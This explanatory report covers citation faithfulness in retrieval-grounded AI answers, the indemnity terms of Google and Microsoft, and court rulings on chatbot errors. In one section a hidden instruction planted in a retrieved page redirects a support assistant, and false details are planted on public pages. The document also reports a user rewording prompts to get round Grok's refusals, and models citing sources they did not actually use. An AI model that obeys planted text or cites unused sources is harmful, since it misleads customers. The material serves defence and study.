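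A citation can be correct even if the model didn't use the source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also helped to cause it. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then cite a retrieved document because it agrees. They call this post-rationalisation. A reader can't distinguish it from a faithful citation, because the answer and the link are the same in both cases.

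They tested for it in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. They collected cited answers to real questions that people had asked Google. They took short phrases that the model had given citations for in these answers, such as "Emperor penguin", and added each one to the end of another document, without any supporting facts. Then they asked the question again with the altered document included. If the model cited that document for the phrase, it was probably matching words instead of using the document's information.

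When the phrase appeared in a random document, the model cited that document 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These rates cover only cases where the model repeated the original phrase.

The paper's abstract overstates this result by describing it as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The 57% applies to documents that the researchers had altered, and some of the relevant ones may have contained genuine support, so it is not the share of Command R+'s ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and that others may behave differently.

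A more direct test is to remove the passage and check whether the answer changes. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions. The model credited the passage 98% of the time when the passage had influenced the answer, but also 65% of the time when it had made no difference. After training on such comparisons, models credited the passage 86% to 92% of the time when it had influenced the answer and 21% to 38% of the time when it had not.

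Researchers can also look inside the model. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal values with values from another run to find which parts affect the result. The researchers could make the model add missing citations by adjusting the parts that influence citing. A retailer can't do this with a commercial model.

A customer may not care how the model arrived at "30 days", as long as the linked page confirms it. The retailer has more reason to care, because a model that answers from memory may keep writing "30 days" after the policy changes to 45. The retailer can test for this by giving the model a private copy of the policy with a different figure and asking the question again. If the answer doesn't change, the model isn't relying on the document.

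### Retrieved pages are untrusted input

Grounding in web pages lets strangers put text into the prompt. The hidden instruction about the fake refund site reached the model only because the assistant had retrieved the page.

A planted falsehood differs from a prompt injection because it contains no instruction. Someone could publish a page with the wrong phone number for the retailer's customer service. A prompt injection filter would not flag the page, and a groundedness checker would accept an answer that repeated the number, since the source supports it. The attacker could do this without access to the retailer's systems, as long as the search finds the page.

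Shopifreaks' *Google's AI Overviews are accurate 91% of the time* (2026) reports that people can manipulate Google's AI Overviews with their own blog posts, as a BBC podcast host demonstrated. Oumi found that Facebook and Reddit, where almost anyone can post, were the second and fourth most common of the 5,380 sources that Google cited. The Decoder reports that Facebook appeared in 7% of incorrect answers and 5% of correct ones. That difference is too small to suggest that such sites caused most of the errors.

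Models don't always repeat the false claims they retrieve. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. Well-known propaganda is probably easier to reject than a wrong phone number, though, because journalists publish corrections that the chatbot can find. The Stanford test suggests that small false details remain a problem.

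The retailer can avoid most of this risk by grounding answers only in documents that its own staff control. It should leave out customer reviews and incoming emails because outsiders write them, even though the retailer stores them. If the assistant needs the web, an allow-list can restrict it to sites such as the courier's. Limiting the assistant's permissions reduces the harm from planted instructions but not from planted falsehoods, so it should also take important details like phone numbers from the retailer's own records.

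### Do readers check citations?

Most people don't seem to check. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This survey figure is self-reported, and it doesn't mean that those users check every answer they read or that a quarter of all answers get checked, since it could include people who click on a link only occasionally.

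In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), people trusted a chatbot's answers significantly more when there were citations, even random ones. The answers had no citations, one or five, and some of the citations were relevant while others were random. Trust was significantly lower among people who checked the citations. This doesn't prove that checking reduces trust, because participants chose whether to check, and those who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to do so.

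A survey that Reeves (2026) describes in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* found that people's trust in an AI answer depends on the news brand it cites. This trust is reasonable if the publisher reported the claim. But when an assistant attributes a mistake to the BBC, the BBC's reputation makes the mistake more convincing, and readers may blame the BBC for it.

People also don't necessarily believe that AI answers are always right. Pew Research Center's *Study* describes a survey in which roughly half of the Americans who use chatbots for news said they at least sometimes saw stories there that they believed were wrong. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes research in which people knew the answers were imperfect but still seemed to prefer them to clicking on individual stories. A general warning that AI can make mistakes may therefore change little,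 because many readers already know this and lack the time to check.

An application can make checking easier by displaying the supporting sentence next to the claim. Customers could then compare "90 days" with "30 days" without opening another page. The retailer's software should copy that sentence from the stored document instead of having the model generate it, since a model can misquote. It should also show the policy's date, so customers have some chance of noticing that a page is out of date.

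## What does a vendor's indemnity cover, and what must the customer do to keep it?

A vendor's indemnity covers certain claims that a model's output, or the data used to train the model, infringes someone's intellectual property. The vendor promises to defend the customer and pay the resulting costs if the customer meets certain conditions. Google covers output only if it is unmodified and comes from a paid service on Google's list, and the cover can lapse if the customer disables a filter or ignores a citation. Microsoft also covers edited output, but customers who build on its Azure models have to instruct the model not to infringe, test for copying, keep the test results and leave certain filters on.

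An indemnity can cover copying that no detector found. Microsoft's filter can't detect when the support assistant copies an armchair description from a rival's catalogue, but Microsoft may still have to defend the retailer if the filter was on at the time.

### Google's two promises

In October 2023, Google Cloud told customers that if they faced a copyright challenge, "we will assume responsibility for the potential legal risks involved". *Shared fate* (Suggs and Venables, 2023) described two indemnities, one for the data Google uses to train its models and one for the output customers generate.

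If a novelist sues the retailer for using Gemini, claiming that Google trained it on her books without permission, the training data indemnity covers the claim even if the retailer's assistant has never reproduced any of her text. If a rival sues because the assistant reproduced the rival's description of an armchair, the claim concerns a particular output, so only the output indemnity can apply.

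According to Suggs and Venables, the training data indemnity wasn't new, because Google already covered intellectual property claims against its services and was only making this explicit. The output indemnity extended that cover to text that customers helped create, which is probably why it has many more conditions. In Google Cloud's *Service Terms*, the exclusions for disabled filters and careless use apply only to claims about output. Under these clauses, the retailer should keep its protection against the novelist's claim even if it switches off a filter.

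Customers get both indemnities without negotiating a separate agreement. Neither clause limits how much Google will pay, so any cap has to come from the customer's main contract.

### Which services and models Google covers

To be covered, output must come from a service on Google's list. The April 2026 list, which Google has since replaced, included the API for Vertex AI, by then renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, but only with generally available versions of Gemini or four other families of Google models (Google Cloud, 2026). It also included grounding with Google Search and Google Maps, and Gemini in Google Workspace, but not the consumer Gemini app.

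A preview version of Gemini doesn't qualify for indemnity, because Google Cloud's *Términos Específicos del Servicio*, the 2025 Spanish version of its terms, excludes pre-release products. It also limits Google's liability for them, with some exceptions, to $25,000 or the limit in the main contract, whichever is lower. In May 2026, Google Cloud clarified that using a pre-release component within a released service doesn't cancel Google's "unrelated commitments" for that service. A retailer that tries a preview feature should still have cover for everything else, although it may not be obvious which commitments are unrelated.

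Google doesn't indemnify customers for other companies' models offered on its platform. The same seems to apply to Google's own open models, because its definition of a "Google Pre-Trained Model" excludes any model released as open.

The indemnity also doesn't cover free services. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* reproduces an earlier version of the clause that excluded any use "subject to credits or free tier usage". The current version excludes services provided "free of charge" and doesn't mention credits. If the retailer generated the armchair description with promotional credits, Google could still argue that the service was free.

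### What else can end Google's cover

Even with an eligible service, Google excludes a claim about output in any of these cases:

- The customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe.
- The customer "disregards, disables, modifies, or circumvents" citations, filters, instructions or other tools for responsible use.
- The customer used the output after the rights holder notified it of a claim.
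- The claim concerns a trademark, and arises from the customer's use of the output in trade.
- The customer lacked the rights to data it used to customise the model or the output.

The first exclusion is stricter than the announcement, in which Suggs and Venables mentioned only customers who tried to infringe intentionally. Under the contract, a customer can also lose coverage through carelessness. If an employee asks for a description "just like the one in our competitor's catalogue", Google could reasonably argue that the retailer should have expected a copy.

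When the rival complains, the retailer should take the description down immediately, even if it disagrees, because the exclusion doesn't appear to depend on whether the complaint is justified. If the retailer leaves the text online while its lawyers consider the complaint, it may lose its cover for that claim.

The indemnity's exclusion for customer data has become broader. Law Insider's version applied only to data used to customise or retrain a model, but Google Cloud's now also applies to data used to "customize such Generated Output". This could include documents in the prompt. If the assistant bases its answers on a supplier's brochure that the retailer has no right to use, the indemnity may not protect the retailer if the supplier sues.

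### Does cleaning a response modify it?

The requirement for unmodified output conflicts with some safety checks. If the application removes a fake refund link from an otherwise useful answer, it has modified the output. Google's terms don't define "unmodified". Encoding an angle bracket seems harmless because the reader sees the same text, but removing a sentence is more doubtful.

The retailer could argue that the edit is unrelated to the claim. If the rival objects to a paragraph about an armchair and the application only removed a link below it, the disputed text is exactly as Gemini wrote it. That reading seems sensible, but Google hasn't promised to follow it. The retailer still shouldn't leave malicious links in its answers to protect an indemnity. It should store the original response with the cleaned one so that it can show what changed.

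Storing the original is harder for answers grounded in Google Search. Google Cloud forbids customers from altering these answers without its written permission, which its documentation may give. It also limits why customers may store them. Customers can keep the answers for up to two years to improve how the application displays them, or in a user's chat history for the user to read. The terms don't list keeping evidence for a future indemnity claim as a permitted purpose, although customers may also keep answers for as long as the law requires. The retailer should ask Google about both restrictions before grounding answers in Search.

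Google Cloud doesn't count the actions an AI agent performs as generated output, and it makes customers solely responsible for what their agents do. If an agent writes and publishes the armchair description, the description is output but publishing it is an action. A rival would probably complain about both, and it's unclear from the terms how the indemnity applies to such a claim.

### From "Fine-Tuned" to "Modified"

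On 29 May 2026, Google renamed the "Fine-Tuned Google Model" a "Modified Google Model" and updated the definition. The term now means one of Google's pre-trained models that a customer has changed using its own data and a Google AI service, for example by training, distilling or fine-tuning it. (Distilling means training one model on another's output.)

The output indemnity still covers these models. If the retailer fine-tunes Gemini on its own product descriptions, the new model's output can qualify, provided the retailer has the rights to those descriptions. Despite the change of name, staff who rewrite the model's text still put Google's indemnity at risk.

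Google has also added the word "modifies" to the exclusion for filters and citations. In the earlier version on Law Insider, the exclusion applied only if a customer "disregards, disables, or circumvents" them. Google's summary of changes includes the new name for the models but not this addition. A customer who relies on an old copy of the terms might assume it can freely adjust a filter as long as it leaves the filter on.

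### Filters that are off by default

Google's four configurable safety filters are off by default, so a customer can leave them all unused without changing a setting. Whether this ends the indemnity depends mainly on what "disregards" means.

The other three verbs don't fit well. The retailer can't disable a filter that was never on, and leaving a setting alone neither modifies nor circumvents it. It would also be odd to say the retailer disregarded the filters when Google advises that the default suits most uses. The next clause in the terms also supports the retailer. It makes customers solely responsible for their "use, non-use, or modification" of safety filters. Google could have included "non-use" in the indemnity's exclusion too, but didn't.

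Google could argue that not using a filter is a form of disregarding it, since the clause about non-use is titled "Modifying, Disregarding, or Disabling Safety Filters". Suggs and Venables also wrote that the indemnity applies only if customers "are using existing and emerging tools", which sounds more active than accepting a default. Google recommends configurable filters for user-facing applications, so the owner of a public support assistant has a weaker excuse for not using them than a company with an internal tool.

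The four filters have little to do with copying a catalogue. But the exclusion covers any tool that helps customers use output "responsibly", and Google doesn't have to show that the missing filter would have prevented the infringement. A court might limit the exclusion to tools relevant to the claim, but the retailer would have to argue for that limit against Google, which it had expected to defend it.

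Taken literally, "modifies" applies even to a customer who makes a filter stricter, though Google almost certainly did not intend that. The safest course for the retailer is probably to turn on all four filters and ask Google to confirm in writing that these settings preserve the indemnity. The filters will block some answers needlessly.

The wording is clearer about filters that are already on. Turning one off, or asking Google to do so, puts the indemnity at risk. Customers can't turn off the citation filter, but they can ignore its results. Google has a much stronger argument for refusing the indemnity if an application discards the source and licence attached to a piece of code than if it never used a harassment filter.

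### Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment

Microsoft's promise originally covered paid commercial Copilot services, but not free products, consumer products or custom-built Copilots. Microsoft later added the Azure OpenAI service, which businesses use to build their own applications on OpenAI's models. It promised to defend these customers and "pay for any adverse judgments" if they had put the required safeguards in place.

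Microsoft's July 2026 terms include several conditions similar to Google's. Customers must have sufficient rights to whatever they put into the service. They can't use the output in a way that they know, or should know, is likely to infringe, and the indemnity doesn't cover trademark claims from use in trade. They also must not have "disabled, evaded, disrupted, or interfered with" the product's filters or other safety systems while producing the disputed output.

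Microsoft treats edited text more generously than Google does. It excludes a modification only if the customer knows or should know that it is likely to infringe, so the retailer keeps its cover when an employee shortens a product description or corrects a measurement.

Microsoft's volume licensing agreements also require customers to defend Microsoft against some intellectual property claims. The commitment suspends that duty for claims about output, but only if the customer has met every condition. If the retailer fails to meet one, it may have to pay for Microsoft's lawyers as well as its own.

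The commitment applies only to a "Covered Product", which Microsoft defines in a separate glossary. According to its *Summary of Changes*, Microsoft clarified the definition on 1 August 2026. Microsoft says early access previews don't qualify.

Customers can't rely on the main terms alone to find out what Microsoft covers. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by a firm of licensing analysts, reports that in June Microsoft removed a paragraph naming Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, as a Covered Product. Microsoft didn't announce the removal. Copilot Studio seems to remain covered, because a separate requirements page, last updated in March, still named it. On that page, Microsoft excludes output from an external model connected to Copilot Studio unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI and meets its requirements.

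### The required mitigations

Customers must also take specific precautions, which Microsoft calls "required mitigations", but only if they use Azure OpenAI or another product whose safety systems they can configure.

Two of Microsoft's requirements apply in every case. First, the application must have a system message that directs the model to prevent copyright infringement. Microsoft provides a sample message. Second, the customer must test whether the application reproduces other people's material and deal with any significant copying that continues. The customer must keep a report of the test results and the measures it took, and give the report to Microsoft if there is a claim.

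For Azure OpenAI, the other requirements depend on what people mainly use the application for:

| Use | Protected material detection | Jailbreak detection | If the filter flags output after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended text, such as journalism or writing assistance | Must block matches | Must block | Not covered |
| Code | Must block or label matches. If it labels them, the customer must follow the cited licence | Must block | Not covered unless the customer follows the cited licence |
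| Images, speech recognition and all other uses | No extra requirement | No extra requirement | No extra requirement |

The difference between text and code makes sense, because a developer can often use copied code lawfully by following its licence, whereas labelling a copied song lyric doesn't make it lawful for the retailer to use.

A retailer's support assistant that answers only questions about returns might fall under "all other uses". Once staff also use it to write product descriptions, it is probably a writing assistant too. The requirements are cumulative, so Microsoft would expect the retailer to meet the requirements for both uses. The retailer would do best to configure the application for open-ended text from the start.

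If the retailer streams answers before the filter has checked them, it loses cover only for text that the filter later flags (see the last column of the table). A copied passage that the filter misses can still be covered.

An agent's custom filters replace those of the underlying model, so developers who leave protected text detection out of the custom set can break the indemnity's condition without deliberately turning anything off.

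The customer has to prove that it met all these requirements. A claim may arrive years after the model wrote the disputed text, and the retailer's current settings won't show what its settings were then, so the retailer should keep a dated record of each change to its system message and filters. When Microsoft adds a requirement for an existing product, customers have six months to comply, but requirements for a new model or feature can take effect at launch.

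Developers who use GitHub Copilot have a simpler rule for keeping their indemnity. They have to either set its filter to block suggestions that match public code or, if they choose to see matches, comply with the cited licences. Microsoft removed the GitHub Copilot section from its product terms in June 2026 because GitHub now has general terms for generative AI.

### One claim under two contracts

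Suppose the assistant's product description copies the rival's armchair text word for word. The retailer publishes it, and the rival sues for £40,000. Defending the case would cost another £60,000.

Under Google's terms, assume that the retailer pays for a generally available version of Gemini through a listed service. It has turned on the configurable filters, published the text unchanged and taken it down when the rival complained. Under Microsoft's terms, assume that it uses Azure OpenAI and has met every requirement for open-ended text. In both cases the vendor would probably have to cover the full £100,000, subject to any cap in the main contract. Each row of this table changes one detail:

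| Change | Google's indemnity | Microsoft's indemnity |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reword one sentence before publishing | Probably lost | Kept, unless the retailer should have known that the new text was likely to infringe |
| The configurable safety filters stay at Google's default, off | Unclear | Not applicable |
| The retailer turns off a hate speech filter that was on | Lost on a literal reading | Lost on a literal reading |
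| The application has no system message against infringement | No specific requirement | Lost |
| Protected text detection labels matches instead of blocking them | Not applicable | Lost |
| Readers see the text before the filter has checked it | No specific rule | Kept, unless the filter later flags the text |
| The retailer can't find its test report | No such requirement | Lost |
| Staff pasted the rival's page into the prompt | Probably lost | Probably lost |
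| The description stays online after the rival complains | Lost | Probably lost |
| The rival sues over its brand name instead | Lost | Lost |

Turning off the hate speech filter may leave the retailer liable for £100,000 under either contract, even though the filter couldn't have detected the copied description. Microsoft's commitment makes no exception for customers who have its approval to turn off a harm filter, so customers applying for that approval should ask how it would affect their cover.

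If the retailer tested its assistant thoroughly but deleted the report, it would be in the same position as one that never ran a test, and could face the same costs. Google's terms don't require a test report, but they are vaguer, so the retailer would be less certain that it had done enough to keep the indemnity.

If staff paste the rival's page into the prompt, the retailer has two problems under each contract. It probably has no right to use the page this way, and it should have expected the output to resemble the page.

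### Other vendors and resold assistants

OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon introduced similar promises at about the same time. In November 2023, OpenAI offered to defend users of ChatGPT Enterprise and its developer platform, but not users of free ChatGPT, against copyright claims. That December, Anthropic announced an indemnity covering commercial customers' authorised use of its services and output. Amazon offered an uncapped indemnity for output from certain Amazon services, including its Titan models. These were the terms at launch, so a customer choosing a vendor now should compare the current contracts, particularly their rules on edited output and unused filters.

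Many retailers buy a finished assistant from a software company instead of building one. The software company is then the model vendor's customer, and the retailer has only the protection in its own contract with that company, which may be none. IPsoft's *Generative AI* terms, for example, exclude claims that output infringes intellectual property from the provider's indemnity. A "powered by Gemini" label on a product page therefore doesn't mean that Google will defend the retailer.

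### Do indemnities make output safer?

There is a reasonable case that indemnities reduce copying. Microsoft's conditions give customers a financial reason to test for copying and to block known lyrics and news articles, which some wouldn't otherwise do. A vendor that pays for infringement also has more reason to reduce copying by its models, and it can fix the problem for all its customers at once.

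But indemnities can also make customers less careful, because people take more risks when someone else bears the cost. Economists call this moral hazard. A retailer that expects Microsoft to pay has less reason to compare its new product descriptions with its competitors'. The indemnity excludes output that the customer should have known was infringing, which limits this effect, but a retailer that never checks may have no reason to suspect a copy.

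The conditions also depend more on the customer's settings than on results. A retailer can meet Microsoft's filter requirement with a detector that doesn't cover its rivals' catalogues, but it loses the indemnity if it turns off Microsoft's detector and uses a better one of its own. The testing requirement seems more useful because it concerns the application's output and obliges the customer to deal with persistent copying.

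Some observers doubt that vendors will pay when a claim arises. Directions on Microsoft (2023), a firm that analyses the company's products and licensing, quotes a critic who suggested that the conditions may act like a "Get Out of Jail Free" card for Microsoft. He was concerned about the requirement that customers have the rights to everything they put into a Copilot. People often don't know whether they do, especially when they rely on an exception to copyright such as fair use. An employee who pastes three sentences from a trade magazine into a prompt may believe this is allowed and learn otherwise only when Microsoft declines to defend the claim.

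Neither Google's terms nor Microsoft's include examples of claims the company accepted or refused, so customers can't tell how strictly either would apply its conditions. A large customer may be able to negotiate clearer wording, but a small retailer will usually have to accept the standard terms. The retailer's best protection is a dated record of its settings, prompts and original responses.

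## Who bears the losses that an indemnity leaves out?

The business that puts a model's output in front of people usually bears these losses first. Depending on its contracts, it may recover some of them from a supplier, a user or an insurer. Rulings so far have differed. A Canadian tribunal made an airline pay for its chatbot's wrong advice, while an American court rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI over an accusation that ChatGPT had invented.

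### Five kinds of loss

Vendors' indemnities for intellectual property don't usually reach any of these losses:

| Loss | Whom the injured person can usually sue | How output controls can help the defence |
|---|---|---|
| False statement to a customer | The business whose assistant made it | Tests and groundedness checks are evidence of reasonable care |
| Defamation | Whoever published the statement, which may include the model's provider | Warnings and efforts to reduce errors helped OpenAI in the US |
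| Leaked personal data | The business that decides how the data is used, and sometimes its suppliers | Redaction and access limits are evidence of adequate security |
| Insecure code | The business that runs or sells the software | Security tests are evidence of care, but don't excuse a broken contractual promise |
| Physical harm | The maker of the product, and often the maker of its software | Safety checks can prevent a defect, but under EU product liability law care alone is no defence |

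If the retailer's support assistant shows one customer's address to another, the customer whose address was leaked can claim compensation from the retailer for financial loss or distress under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. She can also claim from a supplier that broke its own duties under the regulation or ignored the retailer's instructions. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a leak doesn't by itself prove inadequate security, but that the company has to prove its measures were appropriate. A retailer could probably defend a redaction filter that missed one unusual address, but would struggle to defend an order lookup that never checked who was logged in.

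If code is insecure, an indemnity might cover a claim that it copied someone else's program, but wouldn't cover a claim that it let an attacker into the retailer's database.

### Wrong advice from an airline's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, considered a chatbot's false statement about a refund. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within 90 days, but received no refund.

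The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that reasonable reliance on the statement had caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A chatbot is part of the company's website, and the company is responsible for everything on the site.

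The link to the correct page didn't help the airline either. The tribunal found no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another, or check one against the other. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but didn't supply them. It had to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

A groundedness checker that compared the answer with the linked page would probably have caught the contradiction. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision doesn't show how much testing would have counted as reasonable care. The retailer would be in a stronger position if it could produce its test results. But reasonable care isn't always a defence. In the UK, for example, what a trader tells a consumer about a service can become a term of their contract if the consumer took it into account when deciding to buy.

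The sum was small, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to many people. A thousand passengers with the same loss would have cost the airline about $650,000.

### A false accusation and a sceptical reader

The dispute in Walters v. OpenAI began in May 2023, when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about gun rights. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link. After further prompts, it produced a summary that falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Riehl found within about 90 minutes that this was untrue and never published it, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

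A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, before any trial, for three separate reasons. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the main passages:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses" and had seen repeated warnings about errors.
- Walters hadn't proved fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", which roughly means that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. An expert's unchallenged evidence was that OpenAI's efforts to avoid such errors led the industry.
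- Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage, and he hadn't asked for a retraction, which he needed to do to claim punitive damages.

Walters argued that releasing ChatGPT was negligent because OpenAI knew it would sometimes invent things. The court replied that this argument would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful the developer was.

The ruling in *Walters v. OpenAI* gives other companies limited protection. According to Eric Goldman's blog, the claim was so weak that the decision offers only limited guidance. The blog adds that OpenAI is large enough to set the industry standard courts judge it by, which may disadvantage smaller companies. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, argues that warnings may carry less weight as people trust AI more. She expects harder cases when readers believe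 a false statement, act on it or spread it.

In one such claim, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI Overview, one of Google's AI search summaries, had falsely described it as a defendant in a lawsuit by the state's attorney general. The company says it lost customers as a result. If it can prove that, it won't have the problem Walters had with damages.

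In England, a defamation claimant must show that a statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. Tedone thinks Walters might have failed there too, because the only reader didn't believe the accusation. English courts have also not yet settled who counts as the publisher of an AI-generated statement.

OpenAI's warnings helped it, but Air Canada's link to the right policy did not. Much of the difference seems to come from how the readers reacted. Riehl doubted the answer he got and checked it, while Moffatt believed his and spent money. Customers can also reasonably expect a company to be right about its own refunds. So a notice under the chat box that AI can make mistakes would probably give a retailer little protection if its assistant misstated the returns period.

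A safety filter wouldn't have helped much with the accusation, which contained no abuse or threats. A retailer can avoid most of this risk by stopping its assistant from answering questions about people or competitors.

### Memorised lyrics in Munich

The Munich Regional Court took a stricter approach to copyright in GEMA v. OpenAI. GEMA, a German society that manages musicians' rights, sued over the lyrics of nine songs. Its lawyers had switched off web search and asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were. The answers reproduced large parts of five songs and shorter passages from the other four, mixed with invented lines.

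In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (November 2025), LG München I found two kinds of infringement. The models contained copies of the lyrics, and their answers copied the lyrics again and made them available to the public. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that a legal exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of training data but not the training itself.

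OpenAI argued that users were responsible for infringing answers. The court held OpenAI responsible because it had designed the models and trained them on the lyrics, while a simple question only triggered the output. The court accepted that responsibility could pass to users who provoke an infringing answer, but found that these prompts hadn't provoked one.

Fifteen words from one song were enough, even with invented lines around them, because the original was still recognisable. Fifteen words is less than half the usual minimum in research on memorisation.

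The judgment records that researchers have found no complete way to stop a model producing such text or to block it afterwards. The court still ordered OpenAI to stop, or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI asked for six months to comply, but the court refused because GEMA had warned the company a year earlier. The court also found OpenAI at least negligent, since research had shown in 2021 that its models memorised training data. OpenAI therefore owes damages, in an amount still to be decided. Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court* suggests that developers may need output filters along with new licences or retraining.

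The outcomes in Georgia and Munich differed partly because the claims had different legal requirements. Walters had to prove fault, so OpenAI's efforts to prevent errors mattered. Under German copyright law, a court can order a company to stop infringing no matter how careful it has been.

The ruling isn't final, and a case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. In July 2026, the same regional court ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose AI generates music, and threatened fines of the same size (LG München I (2026)). According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court again found that the outputs themselves infringed.

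A retailer facing a claim like GEMA's over its AI assistant might have a vendor's indemnity for the damages and legal costs. But if a court ordered the retailer to switch off the assistant, it would normally bear the lost sales itself, because they are its own loss rather than part of the claim against it.

### When the provider sues the user

Providers can also try to pass losses to their users. In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging he had used its chatbot Grok to create child sexual abuse material. In *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, Brittain (2026) calls the lawsuit one of the first of its kind. Police had arrested the man in February on related criminal charges.

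xAI's suit against a user relies partly on an indemnity that protects the company from claims over its users' conduct, whereas Google's and Microsoft's indemnities protect customers. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* quotes the clause, in which users promise to defend xAI and cover its costs for claims "arising out of or in any way related to" their use of the service. The clause also covers their outputs and any breach of the terms. xAI wants the court to make the user pay if his victims sue the company. Techdirt found no sign that any of them had done so.

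xAI's filters are central to its argument. It alleges that Grok refused the man's prompts, and that he kept altering them to get around its safeguards. As The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* points out, this shifts responsibility from the system to the user. It resembles the exception in Munich for users who provoke an infringing answer, although the two cases fall under different laws.

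The same facts could also hurt xAI, because a victim could argue that a filter is inadequate if one person can defeat it by rewording his requests. xAI said it made 73,604 reports in 2026 to the US centre that collects evidence of child exploitation. The Next Web treats this figure as evidence both that the filters work and that the problem is very large. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualised images in roughly two weeks around the new year.

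Even if xAI wins, the indemnity may be worth little, because few individuals could pay for a large lawsuit. xAI also has to show that users agreed to its terms. KQED, a California broadcaster, reports that people suing the company dispute this, and that courts have been inconsistent about whether changes to online terms bind existing users.

An indemnity from users doesn't stop other people from suing xAI. In November 2026, two state attorneys general sued several of Elon Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images, according to AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

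### Defective software in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't negligent. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially.

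Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, apart from property used only for work. It also covers the loss of data that the person doesn't use professionally. If the retailer's app deletes a customer's family photographs, she may have a claim, but the retailer has none if the same fault deletes its orders table. The directive wouldn't have helped Moffatt, who lost only money.

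The directive applies less clearly to a chatbot's dangerous advice, because it distinguishes software from information. Under the previous directive, the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is only information, as a provider could argue, or whether a system that generates dangerous instructions is itself defective, as an injured customer could reply.

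The injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. But if she has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and will presume a defect if the company refuses. The retailer's filter logs could therefore help either side, by showing that a safety check worked or that staff had ignored months of warnings.

### Who finally pays

The directive doesn't let a company use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. Companies can still agree among themselves how to divide the cost.

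Suppose the retailer sells a heater in the EU under its own brand, which makes it a manufacturer under the directive. A software company supplies the heater's control program, which uses an AI model to choose the temperature. The model returns 95 degrees instead of 25, the program doesn't cap the temperature, and a customer suffers burns. A court puts her damages at €40,000. She can claim the full amount from either company.

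If she claims it from the retailer, the contract between the two companies could lead to any of these results:

| Contract between the companies | Retailer finally pays | Software company finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| The software company indemnifies the retailer in full | €0 | €40,000 |
| The software company's liability to the retailer is capped at €10,000 | €30,000 | €10,000 |
| The retailer indemnifies the software company in full | €40,000 | €0 |

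The customer receives €40,000 in each case. The table assumes that the contract terms are valid and that both companies can pay. If the software company goes bankrupt, the retailer may bear the whole loss even with a full indemnity. If the contract has no terms on who bears the loss, national law determines how much the retailer can recover.

An upper limit of 30 degrees in the program would have prevented the injury, and it would have cost almost nothing.

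### What insurers now exclude

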